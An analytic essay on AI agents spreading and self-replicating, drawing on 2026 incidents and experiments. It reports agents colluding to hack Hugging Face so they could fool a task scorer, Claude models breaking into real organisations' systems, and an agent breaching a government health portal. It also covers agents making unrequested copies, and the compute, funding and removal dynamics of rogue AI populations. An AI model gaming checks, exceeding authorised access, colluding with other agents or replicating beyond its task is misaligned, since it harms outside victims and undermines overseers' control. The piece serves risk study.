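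In the simplest case, an AI system spreads because a person tells it to. All the laboratory worms spread this way, and one person with an open-weight model could start an outbreak, so the danger doesn't depend on AI systems having any inclination to spread. But such an outbreak requires someone who wants it, and the police can look for that person. An AI system could also spread to complete a task, even if the user who assigned the task didn't want it to spread. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns agents that overstepped while pursuing a task, and more of it involves breaking into systems than self-copying.

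### What OpenAI's agents were looking for at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a specified flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

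On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI studying the messages and the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

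Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without breaking in. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them looked for a way to fool it. They hoped that Hugging Face, which hosts AI datasets, would have records of earlier ExploitGym runs that showed how the scoring worked.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, most of them from 11 July onward. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 had mentioned in their reasoning that they were interested in the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

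Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs, and it later quarantined the research model's weights.

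OpenAI did not report any copy of the model running on anyone else's machines, so it could still switch the agents off. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents will attack outsiders to complete a task, but only indirect evidence that they would copy themselves to do so.

### Working for the collective

The incident also includes the closest case so far to agents having an aim that nobody gave them. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about what would help with their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group, such as passwords and access to more machines.

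Some agents went further and ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances. One agreed to try something that might crash its run beyond recovery, announced the attempt to the others, and never reported back. Another wrote: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

A reasonable test of whether an agent has an aim of its own is whether it keeps pursuing that aim when doing so no longer helps its task. These agents partly pass, but the group's main project was to cheat on ExploitGym, so its purpose still came indirectly from the tasks. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, which may explain their habit of helping.

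Their willingness to be sacrificed is evidence against a drive to survive, at least in those agents. This is only partly reassuring, because a population of copies might be harder to remove if individual copies would accept losses for the sake of the rest. Bee colonies, for example, do very well even though worker bees die defending the hive.

### Anthropic's three intrusions

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Each of the six was a hacking exercise with a fictional target, and Anthropic had mistakenly told the model that it had no internet access.

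In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

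The Mythos run is the most relevant to spread. To publish the software, the model needed an account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, though nobody had told it to get money. They all failed, and it then found a free email service. An agent that needed more compute for its task might look for compute in the same way.

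Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often Claude would attack outsiders when given the opportunity, because most runs may never have presented one. Anthropic later tried to measure this directly by rebuilding the Mythos situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real situation might be lower.

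In August the company found a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to coordinate with other agents in any of the four incidents. According to its first report, no model tried to copy itself out in the original three.

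### The Medicare portal

A company telling an AI to hack could explain the cases above, but it is a less likely explanation for the breach of an Australian government website. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent was doing a health research task when it got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and accessed both public and non-public data.

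The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity because of the Hugging Face attack, and notified the government on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's statement and newspaper reports, says the agent reached four government systems in all.

The harm seems to have been small, and there is no sign that the agent copied itself. But it was looking for health statistics, an ordinary task that gave it no good reason to break into a government server. If such a task can lead to a break-in, a great deal of everyday work could lead to task-driven spread.

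### Tests in which nobody ordered the copying

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would start extra copies of an online service when their instructions never mentioned copying. The agents were in charge of the service, which ran on a cluster, a group of machines that share work, and they had tools for copying it. The researchers tested 21 models, counting some twice because they ran them with and without step-by-step reasoning, and gave each one ten trials in each of two situations.

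In the first situation, too many requests were arriving and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. Starting more copies is the normal way to do this, and three running copies were enough. Claude Sonnet 4 never ran more than three. Qwen-2.5-72b, an Alibaba model, exceeded three in every trial and started 66 copies over the ten trials, when only about 20 were needed.

In the other situation, the agent had to keep the service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it to save resources. The process would also shut down any copies added to the same group, so the agent could succeed only by setting up a separate group that the process did not touch.

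| Model | Too many copies, heavy load | Made any copy, under shutdown | Set up a separate group, under shutdown | Too many copies, under shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

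The paper's main finding is that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, meaning they made more copies than the job required. In the shutdown test, 18 of the 21 made at least one copy and 11 made too many. The pressure did not affect every model the same way, since o4-mini and Qwen-2.5-72b made too many copies less often under shutdown than under heavy load. Each model had only ten trials, so one that never made too many copies in testing might still do so about a quarter of the time.

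The researchers also tried forbidding the agent to use any of the cluster's resources in the heavy-load test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then stopped copying itself, and o4-mini went from copying itself in 90% of trials to 20%. When they added a warning that a failed agent would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini's rate rose to 30%. Zhang and colleagues see this rise as a worrying sign of self-preservation, but it is a difference of one trial in ten. They also write that the Claude models complied with the ban, yet in their results Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial despite it, which seems more worrying than the rise in o4-mini's rate.

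*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a termination-threat test, but it should not count as a second piece of evidence. It comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Zhang and colleagues work, and it has the same instructions as the shutdown test and almost exactly the same figures. The main difference is that the results for one Qwen model with and without reasoning are swapped. This matters for the claim that reasoning makes models copy more cautiously, because for that model one version of the shutdown table supports the claim and the other contradicts it.

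These experiments show that agents will copy themselves without being told to when copying helps with the task, and that they often make more copies than the task needs. They don't show that an agent would copy itself to survive. The agent's "primary mission", according to its instructions, was to keep the service available. Because the agent was part of the service, saving itself and following its instructions required the same actions. A better test would compare agents protecting their own service with agents protecting someone else's. If both groups made the same number of copies, self-preservation would explain little of the copying.

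The copying was also much easier than escape, because the agents already had permission to start copies and everything stayed on one cluster. The closed models ran on their developers' machines, so a "copy" of Claude included only the service that called it, not its weights. All the models in the copying tests date from 2025 or earlier.

### Trained behaviour, negligence or knowing trespass

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, thinks the Hugging Face agents did what their training had taught them. He explained the message board to the Associated Press by saying "they were rewarded for communicating with each other". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade called the episode negligence, although he sits on an OpenAI advisory council. McKerchar takes a similar view of Anthropic's intrusions in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos. He considers them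 a containment failure that ordinary security measures would have prevented.

A lot of evidence supports this reading. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. It thinks the unauthorised messaging grew out of training on tasks where agents were supposed to cooperate, which is close to Misra's explanation. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get.

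Wijk and colleagues emphasise that the agents knew they were doing something they shouldn't. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few declined on ethical grounds. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

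These readings are compatible, because Misra explains where the behaviour came from, while the investigators describe what it was like. A person whose parents taught them to steal can still know that stealing is wrong. It is not very reassuring that the agents only did what their training taught them if that training taught them to treat a limit as an obstacle.

The evidence of the agents' knowledge is also limited because it depends on what they wrote, which may not match what produced their actions. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Some of the attacking agents had run on that model, and the investigators found that it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view.

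Anthropic now judges its own incidents more harshly than it first did. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had said it was in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model that had stopped by itself also looks less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

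Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions while it had internet access that the institute had deliberately given it. That makes a mistaken belief about a simulation an even weaker excuse in this case.

The negligence reading is less reassuring about rogue proliferation than about a company's own tests. OpenAI can put its agents behind better barriers and give them better instructions, but a copy running on someone else's machine would lack both, as would an open-weight model whose user had left them out. The only safeguards left would be those that training had built into the model.

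### Why the copying might not stop when the task does

If agents spread only to finish a task, the spread should end when the task does. Copies cost money and need attention, and an agent with nothing left to do has no reason to keep them. There were signs of this at Hugging Face, where the agent that had organised much of the cheating project lost interest in the attack once the other agents found no connection between Hugging Face and its own task.

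But many tasks never end. "Keep this service available" is an ordinary instruction, and the agents in the shutdown test could have kept obeying it indefinitely. An agent that will not give up will also never finish an impossible task. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the OpenAI message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI now wants to train its models to stop safely when a task is broken.

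A project can also continue after the agents that started it have stopped running. The agent that set up the message board wrote up its findings for a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer became the project's main organiser. Other agents left behind small programs to report on the scorer after the agents' own runs had ended. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, it wiped an earlier message board, but agents had a new one within days. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier ones had invented.

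Even a task with a clear end may leave some copies running, because each of them has to find out that it is over. Suppose 700 copies are working on a task, and each has a one in a thousand chance of missing the signal to stop. The chance that at least one carries on is

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

If each copy has a one in a hundred chance of missing the message to stop, the chance that at least one misses it is 99.9%. Real failures would probably come in clusters, such as when a whole group of copies loses its connection. This would make a clean stop more likely, but would leave more copies running when a stop fails. A leftover copy is harmless if it finishes its work and sits idle. If its instructions still tell it to keep enough copies running, it could start the population again, and natural selection would then favour the copies that never got the message.

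An agent with its own aim would lack even this weak restraint. There is little evidence of such agents so far, and the main reason to worry about AI systems spreading without being told to is that they might do so while carrying out assigned tasks.

### Whether any copies are already on the loose

The agents in these incidents took passwords and data, and in one case published software that ran on strangers' machines, but none of the accounts describes an AI system that kept itself running outside its developer's control. In October 2026, Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical.

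However, the developers' reviews could easily miss a real escape, because they cover the companies' own records, where an open-weight model running on a stranger's server leaves no trace. Victims can't be relied on to notice either. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, and it was OpenAI that told the Australian government about the Medicare breach, 84 days after it happened. A copy that used little of its host's computing power might go unnoticed for at least as long.

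## Where the copies would run and what they would live on

Hardware is probably the main limit on how far AI systems could spread. Most machines on the internet can't run a capable model at a useful speed, and the owners of machines that can run one usually have other work for them. A copy might go unnoticed if it used little of its host's computing power, but then it couldn't do much thinking.

### Why most machines are too slow

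A model produces text one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory, so the weights need to be in fast memory. The H100, a common data-centre processor, can read about 3,300 gigabytes a second. At one byte per weight, it can read a model with 27 billion weights about 120 times a second, which gives a single agent up to 120 tokens a second. A desktop computer can read its main memory at perhaps 80 gigabytes a second, enough for about three tokens a second. At those speeds, a 300,000-token task would take an agent about 40 minutes on the H100 and more than a day on the desktop.

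A model can need a lot of memory without needing much arithmetic. Air and colleagues ran their 27-billion-weight model on one A100, an older data-centre processor, and their 122-billion-weight model on two H100s. The larger model uses only about 10 billion of its weights for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token than the smaller one. But the next token may use different weights, so all 122 billion have to stay in memory.

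Engineers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, usually with a small loss of quality. At half a byte per weight, the 27-billion-weight model takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. The files for open-weight models are usually easy to get. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent decided by itself to download the public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was running on.

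### A frontier-scale model on 20 servers

If a model is too big for one server, several servers can each hold part of it, but the links between them then affect how well it runs. In the Alignment Forum debate of 2024, Hjalmar Wijk made a rough estimate of how well this would work for a model of 10 trillion weights, which takes up ten terabytes at one byte per weight. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. Sixteen servers would only just hold the weights, so he assumed 20, which leaves room for the text the model is working on.

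The servers would work like an assembly line. Each one does its part of the calculation for a token and sends the result, about 32 kilobytes, to the next. Wijk assumed a link that carries one gigabyte a second, a speed that another commenter had called normal for a data centre. The most it could carry is

1,000,000,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 30,000 tokens per second

He halved this to 15,000 to be realistic. The processors would then run at only 20–25% of capacity, because they would spend most of their time waiting for the link. He called the link "borderline" and warned that it could limit a model much more if it used a smaller share of its weights per token.

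That is still enough for about 300 agents to share the 20 servers at 50 tokens a second each. But the servers would need to be close together to run at that speed. Distance hardly mattered when Palisade's agents copied files between continents, but it matters here because every token has to pass through all 20 servers before the model can start on the next one. If the servers were in different cities and each step took 30 milliseconds, one token would take 0.6 seconds and a 1,000-token answer would take ten minutes. The servers could work on many agents' answers at once, so total output might remain high, but each agent would react slowly.

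Wijk put these figures together hastily, and the hardware has changed since. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Nvidia now earns most of its AI revenue from a newer processor, the B300, and less than 10% from the H100. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 40 of them could run the ten-terabyte model. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 processors each, according to Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), and the links inside a rack are hundreds of times faster than the link Wijk assumed.

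A little over half of one rack could therefore do the work of his 20 servers, without the bottleneck that worried him. But a full rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 80 average American homes, and needs liquid cooling. Newer hardware therefore makes a frontier-scale model easier to run, but only in a building designed to supply that much power and cooling.

### Who has the processors

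By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI processors equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and about 16 million of these were probably running, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected the total to roughly triple again in 2026, which would bring the number running to nearly 50 million. An "H100-equivalent" measures arithmetic speed, so one new processor can count as two or more (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). The figures cover only processors made for AI, not gaming cards.

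Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips or computing power abroad, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in the chip newsletter *Weekly* (2026).

The owners of AI chips rent out much of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading AI developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, about 38% of the total running. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of it rented. Other customers want the rest, and the price of an hour on an AI processor rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that few processors were idle.

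If a rogue population somehow got 1% of the 16 million, or 160,000 H100s, it could run 1,000 sets of Wijk's 20 servers, enough to support about 300,000 agents at once. That number would be alarming, but it is a thousandth of the 300 million that Karnofsky imagined running on a developer's hardware.

### What one gaming card can run

Gaming cards are spread much more widely than data-centre processors. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top-of-the-range card, then under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier, with an average lag of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

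If the gap for one card is still 6 to 12 months, such a card should match Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, between August 2026 and February 2027. In Palisade's tests, Opus 4.6 set up working copies 81% of the time when it did not refuse. The local-AI entrepreneur Ahmad Osman made a more cautious forecast in a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026). He expected a card with 32 gigabytes of memory to match GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models, in late 2027. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, but only on a simplified test of replication. A small model could plausibly get good at copying itself about a year before it matched GLM-5.2 at everything else.

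Benchmarks may also overstate how well small models work as agents. Guan and colleagues found that models small enough to run on one processor tended to lose track of long tasks, retry things that had already failed, and forget passwords they had found earlier. The team's harness made up for much of this, but a population of copies that had to earn money to keep running would face a wider range of tasks than the harness was built for.

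### What crime already earns from other people's computers

A copy could get compute by using stolen access to someone else's model, by hijacking a machine and running its own model there, or by renting a machine with money from work or crime. Human criminals have tried all three, and their results give some idea of how much money is involved.

Cryptocurrency mining, which turns computing power into money, is the best precedent for earning a living from hijacked machines. In 2018 the security company Proofpoint described Smominru, a botnet of more than 526,000 Windows machines that mined about $8,500 worth of the currency Monero a day, or 1.6 cents per machine. At $2 an hour for a data-centre processor, that income would have rented about 177 processors, barely enough for one set of Wijk's 20 servers.

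Mining is also wasteful. Another security company, Sysdig, calculated in 2022 that one group of miners had cost its victims about $53 in cloud bills for every dollar it made. If a hijacked machine had a suitable processor, a rogue population would do better to run its model there than to mine on it and rent another machine.

Criminals already hijack machines that were set up to run AI. Microsoft (2026) found attackers mining cryptocurrency on these machines and making money from their computing power in other ways. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* describes an operation that searched for unprotected AI servers, hijacked them and resold access to the models.

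A copy that reaches its model through a stolen account doesn't need hardware that can run the model. It only needs a computer to run its harness, and almost any computer can do that. Sysdig estimated in 2024 that a thief using a single stolen account could run up costs of more than $46,000 a day. But the account's owner will see the bill, and the company that provides the model can close the account, which is half of what Rob T. Lee meant by a leash.

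### The agent that looked for models to hijack

A case made public in October 2026 shows how an agent could use stolen access to keep running. The security company Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. That summer, the operators of an attack agent sent the decoy their complete instructions, apparently believing a real model would carry them out. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent was to search the internet for exposed AI models and use them to plan its attacks, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It had about 74 tools, and its tasks included stealing data and passwords and installing cryptocurrency miners.

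At ten seconds per step, 100,000 steps would take about 12 days. Meanwhile, the owners of the hijacked models would pay for the agent's reasoning, and the mining would earn money for the agent's operators. The operators would also stay anonymous and avoid any ban by an AI company. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) also reports that a second request reached the decoy a day later from a different address, with a mining script that seemed to be meant for camera servers.

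People wrote the instructions, released the agent and would have kept the profits, so this was not a rogue AI. Neither report describes the agent setting up copies of itself. The decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so the case shows what the operators intended but not how well the agent worked. Symantec said none of the individual techniques was new.

The case weakens the argument that an agent must either pay for its compute or depend on a commercial AI company. A hijacked server running an open-weight model costs the agent nothing, and the model's developer can't switch it off. The server's owner can, but the agent can then look for another. The case wasn't isolated. Between March and May 2026, decoys run by Zenity Labs caught three separate operators using hijacked AI servers to power hacking tools.

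Unprotected servers are limited in number, though, and many people seem to be looking for them. Symantec's single decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, most of them searching for models or trying stolen keys. Rogue copies would have to compete with these searchers, and fewer servers would be available each time an owner secured one.

### What a copy would have to earn

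A copy that rents its hardware has to cover

daily cost = number of processors × price per hour × 24

OpenAI's spending gives a rough price for renting computing power. The company reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, while its compute grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If compute grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents over the year, so each one cost about $2 an hour. This is at the top of the $1–2 range that Air and colleagues give. A small customer might pay more than OpenAI, and prices have risen since.

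| Model | Hardware | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | Good laptop | Under $1, for electricity |
| 27 billion weights, compressed | One gaming card | About $5, for electricity and a share of the card's price |
| 27 billion weights | One data-centre processor | $48 |
| 122 billion weights | Two data-centre processors | $96 |
| 10 trillion weights | 160 H100s | $7,680 |

Suppose a copy on one rented processor does freelance jobs for $20 each, and customers accept half of its work. It would need to attempt about five jobs a day to cover its daily cost of $48. If it lost its accounts so often that it could work only two days in three, it would need to attempt more than seven on each working day. Both workloads seem manageable for an agent that can work around the clock.

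Finding customers who would pay $20 is harder. Anyone else can rent the same processor, run the same open-weight model and offer the same work, without having to hide. If the work pays much more than the rent, other people will take it up, and the price will fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of AI performance on benchmarks has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. If pay for the same work fell as fast, a copy that earned $100 a day at first would stop covering its rent after four to six months, unless it switched to a better model.

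Pay will probably not fall quite that fast, since customers are slow to change suppliers. But honest work seems unlikely to support a large rogue population for long. The population would have an advantage mainly in crime, where honest competitors won't go.

A rogue population could fund even a frontier-scale model through crime. One ransom of $5 million, the average that Rohlf gives for 2024, would keep Wijk's 160 processors running for about 650 days. A bigger obstacle than money is that the supplier of 160 closely connected processors is likely to know quite a lot about its customer.

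Money matters more for a very large population. The Rogue Replication Timeline, a scenario based on *AI 2027*, describes about 100,000 rogue AI systems by November 2026, 70% of them trying to earn an income. If each needed its own processor at $48 a day, they would cost about $1.75 billion a year, roughly twice the total ransomware payments that the analysis company Chainalysis counted in 2024. If ten systems shared each processor, the cost would fall to $175 million, which criminals could conceivably raise. The forecast of 100,000 systems looks far too high, since Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical in October 2026.

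### Which models could live on the open internet

Models with up to about 30 billion weights could run on scattered machines. They fit on one good gaming graphics card or one data-centre processor, and homes, universities and small companies all have some of these. The copies could keep running after the loss of any one data centre, and might pay nothing for their hardware. They could also spread to household devices such as TV boxes, but these would add very little computing power.

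The largest open-weight models are harder to run. A model with one trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight H100s. Renting that server would cost $384 a day. Quite a few companies and laboratories own such servers, so a population might run some copies this way, but the machines are expensive and their owners tend to keep them busy. A copy would probably have to rent one or take it from someone using it.

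A ten-terabyte frontier model needs a data centre, or at least a room with similar power, cooling and fast links. Splitting it among machines around the world would make every agent very slow. Scattered agents could still use such a model through stolen accounts, but only until the provider noticed. The most capable AI systems are therefore the least able to run on machines scattered across the internet, although small models can do more each year of what only the largest could do before.

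## Whether copies would multiply faster than they are removed

A rogue population could find enough hardware and still die out if people removed copies faster than the copies made new ones. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models copying and removal for AI systems that break into computers and copy themselves onto them. The model is offered as a toy theory, with no claim that it predicts real numbers, but it shows what an outbreak would need in order to grow.

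### Copies that work alone

Suppose a population has N copies, and each one keeps trying to set up more. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ copies on average. In the time one attempt takes, a fraction μ of the existing copies disappears, because somebody finds them, an account closes or the money runs out. On average the population gains κqN copies and loses μN, so it changes by

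N(κq − μ)

The population of copies grows only if q, the share of copying attempts that succeed, is greater than the break-even rate μ/κ. If each success adds one copy and a tenth of the population disappears in the time a copy takes to make one attempt, more than one attempt in ten has to succeed. The size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows, because doubling the number of copies doubles both the new copies and the losses.

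Palisade Research measured a 9% success rate for a model's first copy. At that rate, a copy needs about 11 attempts to replace itself. If each attempt takes an hour, the average copy has to survive for more than 11 hours for the number of copies to grow, which would be easy on machines nobody is watching. If only one attempt in 1,000 worked on the open internet, where targets are harder, the average copy would have to survive for about six weeks.

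### How cooperation creates a critical population size

In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in water containing toxic colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now speak of a strong Allee effect when cooperation matters so much that populations below a certain size shrink and larger ones grow. Crawley and Tanaka argue that AI agents could show the same effect, because agents that pool their discoveries, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, can succeed where a lone agent would fail.

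In this version of the model, all N copies work on one joint attempt. It succeeds with probability p(N) and then adds κ new copies for every existing one, so the population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through branching possibilities. More copies can explore more branches, but every further step multiplies the number of branches, so each extra copy helps less than the one before:

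p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ copies that somebody has tested, and β is the collaboration gain, which measures how much larger groups help. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a group of 16 copies succeeds 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20% and β is 0.035. Then

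N_crit = 16 × (0.90 ÷ 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A laboratory that tested 16 copies would see them die out and might conclude that the model was safe, even though 500 copies of it would be expected to multiply.

A small change in the break-even rate moves the threshold a lot, because cooperation helps so little in this example. Doubling the number of copies removes only 2.4% of the failures.

| Break-even success rate | Critical population size |
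|---|---|
| 0.15 | 82 |
| 0.20 | 463 |
| 0.25 | about 2,900 |
| 0.30 | about 21,000 |
| 0.50 | about 315 million |

Raising the removal rate from 0.20 to 0.25, an increase of a quarter, makes the critical size more than six times as large. On these numbers, moderately better defence could leave any population that is likely to get loose too small to grow.

The result is just as sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for self-replication. The nearest data come from OpenAI, which tested groups of 1, 4 and 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to those results and got values of β from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how long the model reasoned. In the example above, that range puts the critical size between about 90 and 1,800. They note that many other curves would fit three data points.

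One recommendation, called population pacing, is to raise the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measure how their success changes. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but it has published results on hacking tasks only for groups of up to 16.

If a critical size exists, a single escaped copy would probably fail, and hundreds or thousands of agents escaping together would be the bigger worry. A critical size would also weaken Hjalmar Wijk's argument that rogue copies could survive in separate cells. Ten isolated cells of 100 copies would total 1,000, but each cell would be below the threshold of 463 and would shrink. The cells could pass the threshold only by cooperating, and they would then lose the protection of staying separate.

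### Running out of targets and getting noticed

Two of the model's assumptions make it easier for the copies to spread. It treats targets as unlimited, so each copy produces new ones at the same rate in a population of a million as in one of a thousand. It also assumes that the same fraction of copies disappears however many there are, although a large outbreak would presumably attract more attention than a small one.

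The threshold might not exist if the loss rate rose with the population instead of staying constant. In the example, each doubling of the population raises the chance of success by about two percentage points. If each doubling also raised the break-even rate by two points, because more people were looking for the copies, the chance of success would always stay below the break-even rate and a population of any size would shrink.

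Crawley and Tanaka test other assumptions about cooperation. If copies increasingly duplicate each other's work, the threshold in their example rises from 463 to about 1,700. If copies in large groups hinder each other enough, there is also an upper limit, and only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

Their equation also follows the average, which can be misleading when everything depends on one joint attempt. Suppose a success doubles the population and a fifth of the copies disappear each time. At the critical size, there is a 20% chance of growing by 80% and an 80% chance of shrinking by 20%, which average out to no change. But one success and four failures leave

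1.8 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.74

of the original population. A few lucky populations would grow enormously while most dwindled. The effect is smaller when each success adds fewer copies, but a population that had only just passed the threshold would still have a good chance of dying out.

### What happened to earlier worms

Ordinary malware offers some evidence on this question. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first internet worms on the evening of 2 November 1988. It attacked two kinds of Unix computer and, by the usual estimate, reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet, mostly overnight. It often reinstalled itself on machines that already had it, and the extra copies slowed them so much that the problem was obvious. Programmers at several universities worked out a fix within about a day, and the outbreak was largely over within days. Removal went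 well because the internet was small and expert administrators looked after most of it.

Mirai, which appeared on 1 August 2016, attacked devices such as home routers and cameras whose owners had never changed the factory password. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that it doubled every 76 minutes in its first hours. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) counted nearly 65,000 infected devices after 20 hours. If Mirai had kept doubling at the early rate, it would have passed 200 billion devices by the end of the second day. Instead it levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 because it ran out of devices it could get into. A forecast can therefore reasonably assume unlimited targets for the first day of an outbreak, but not for much longer.

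Mirai grew again after its author published the code and others adapted it. It peaked at about 600,000 devices at the end of November and had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Restarting a device wiped Mirai from its memory, but a device that still had its factory password could catch it again within minutes.

Conficker lasted much longer. On 23 October 2008, about a month before the worm appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, but the worm still infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses then took over the addresses it contacted for instructions. This made the botnet useless to its owners but left the worm on the machines. More than five million still had it in early 2011. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found it on nearly a million six years after the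 takeover.

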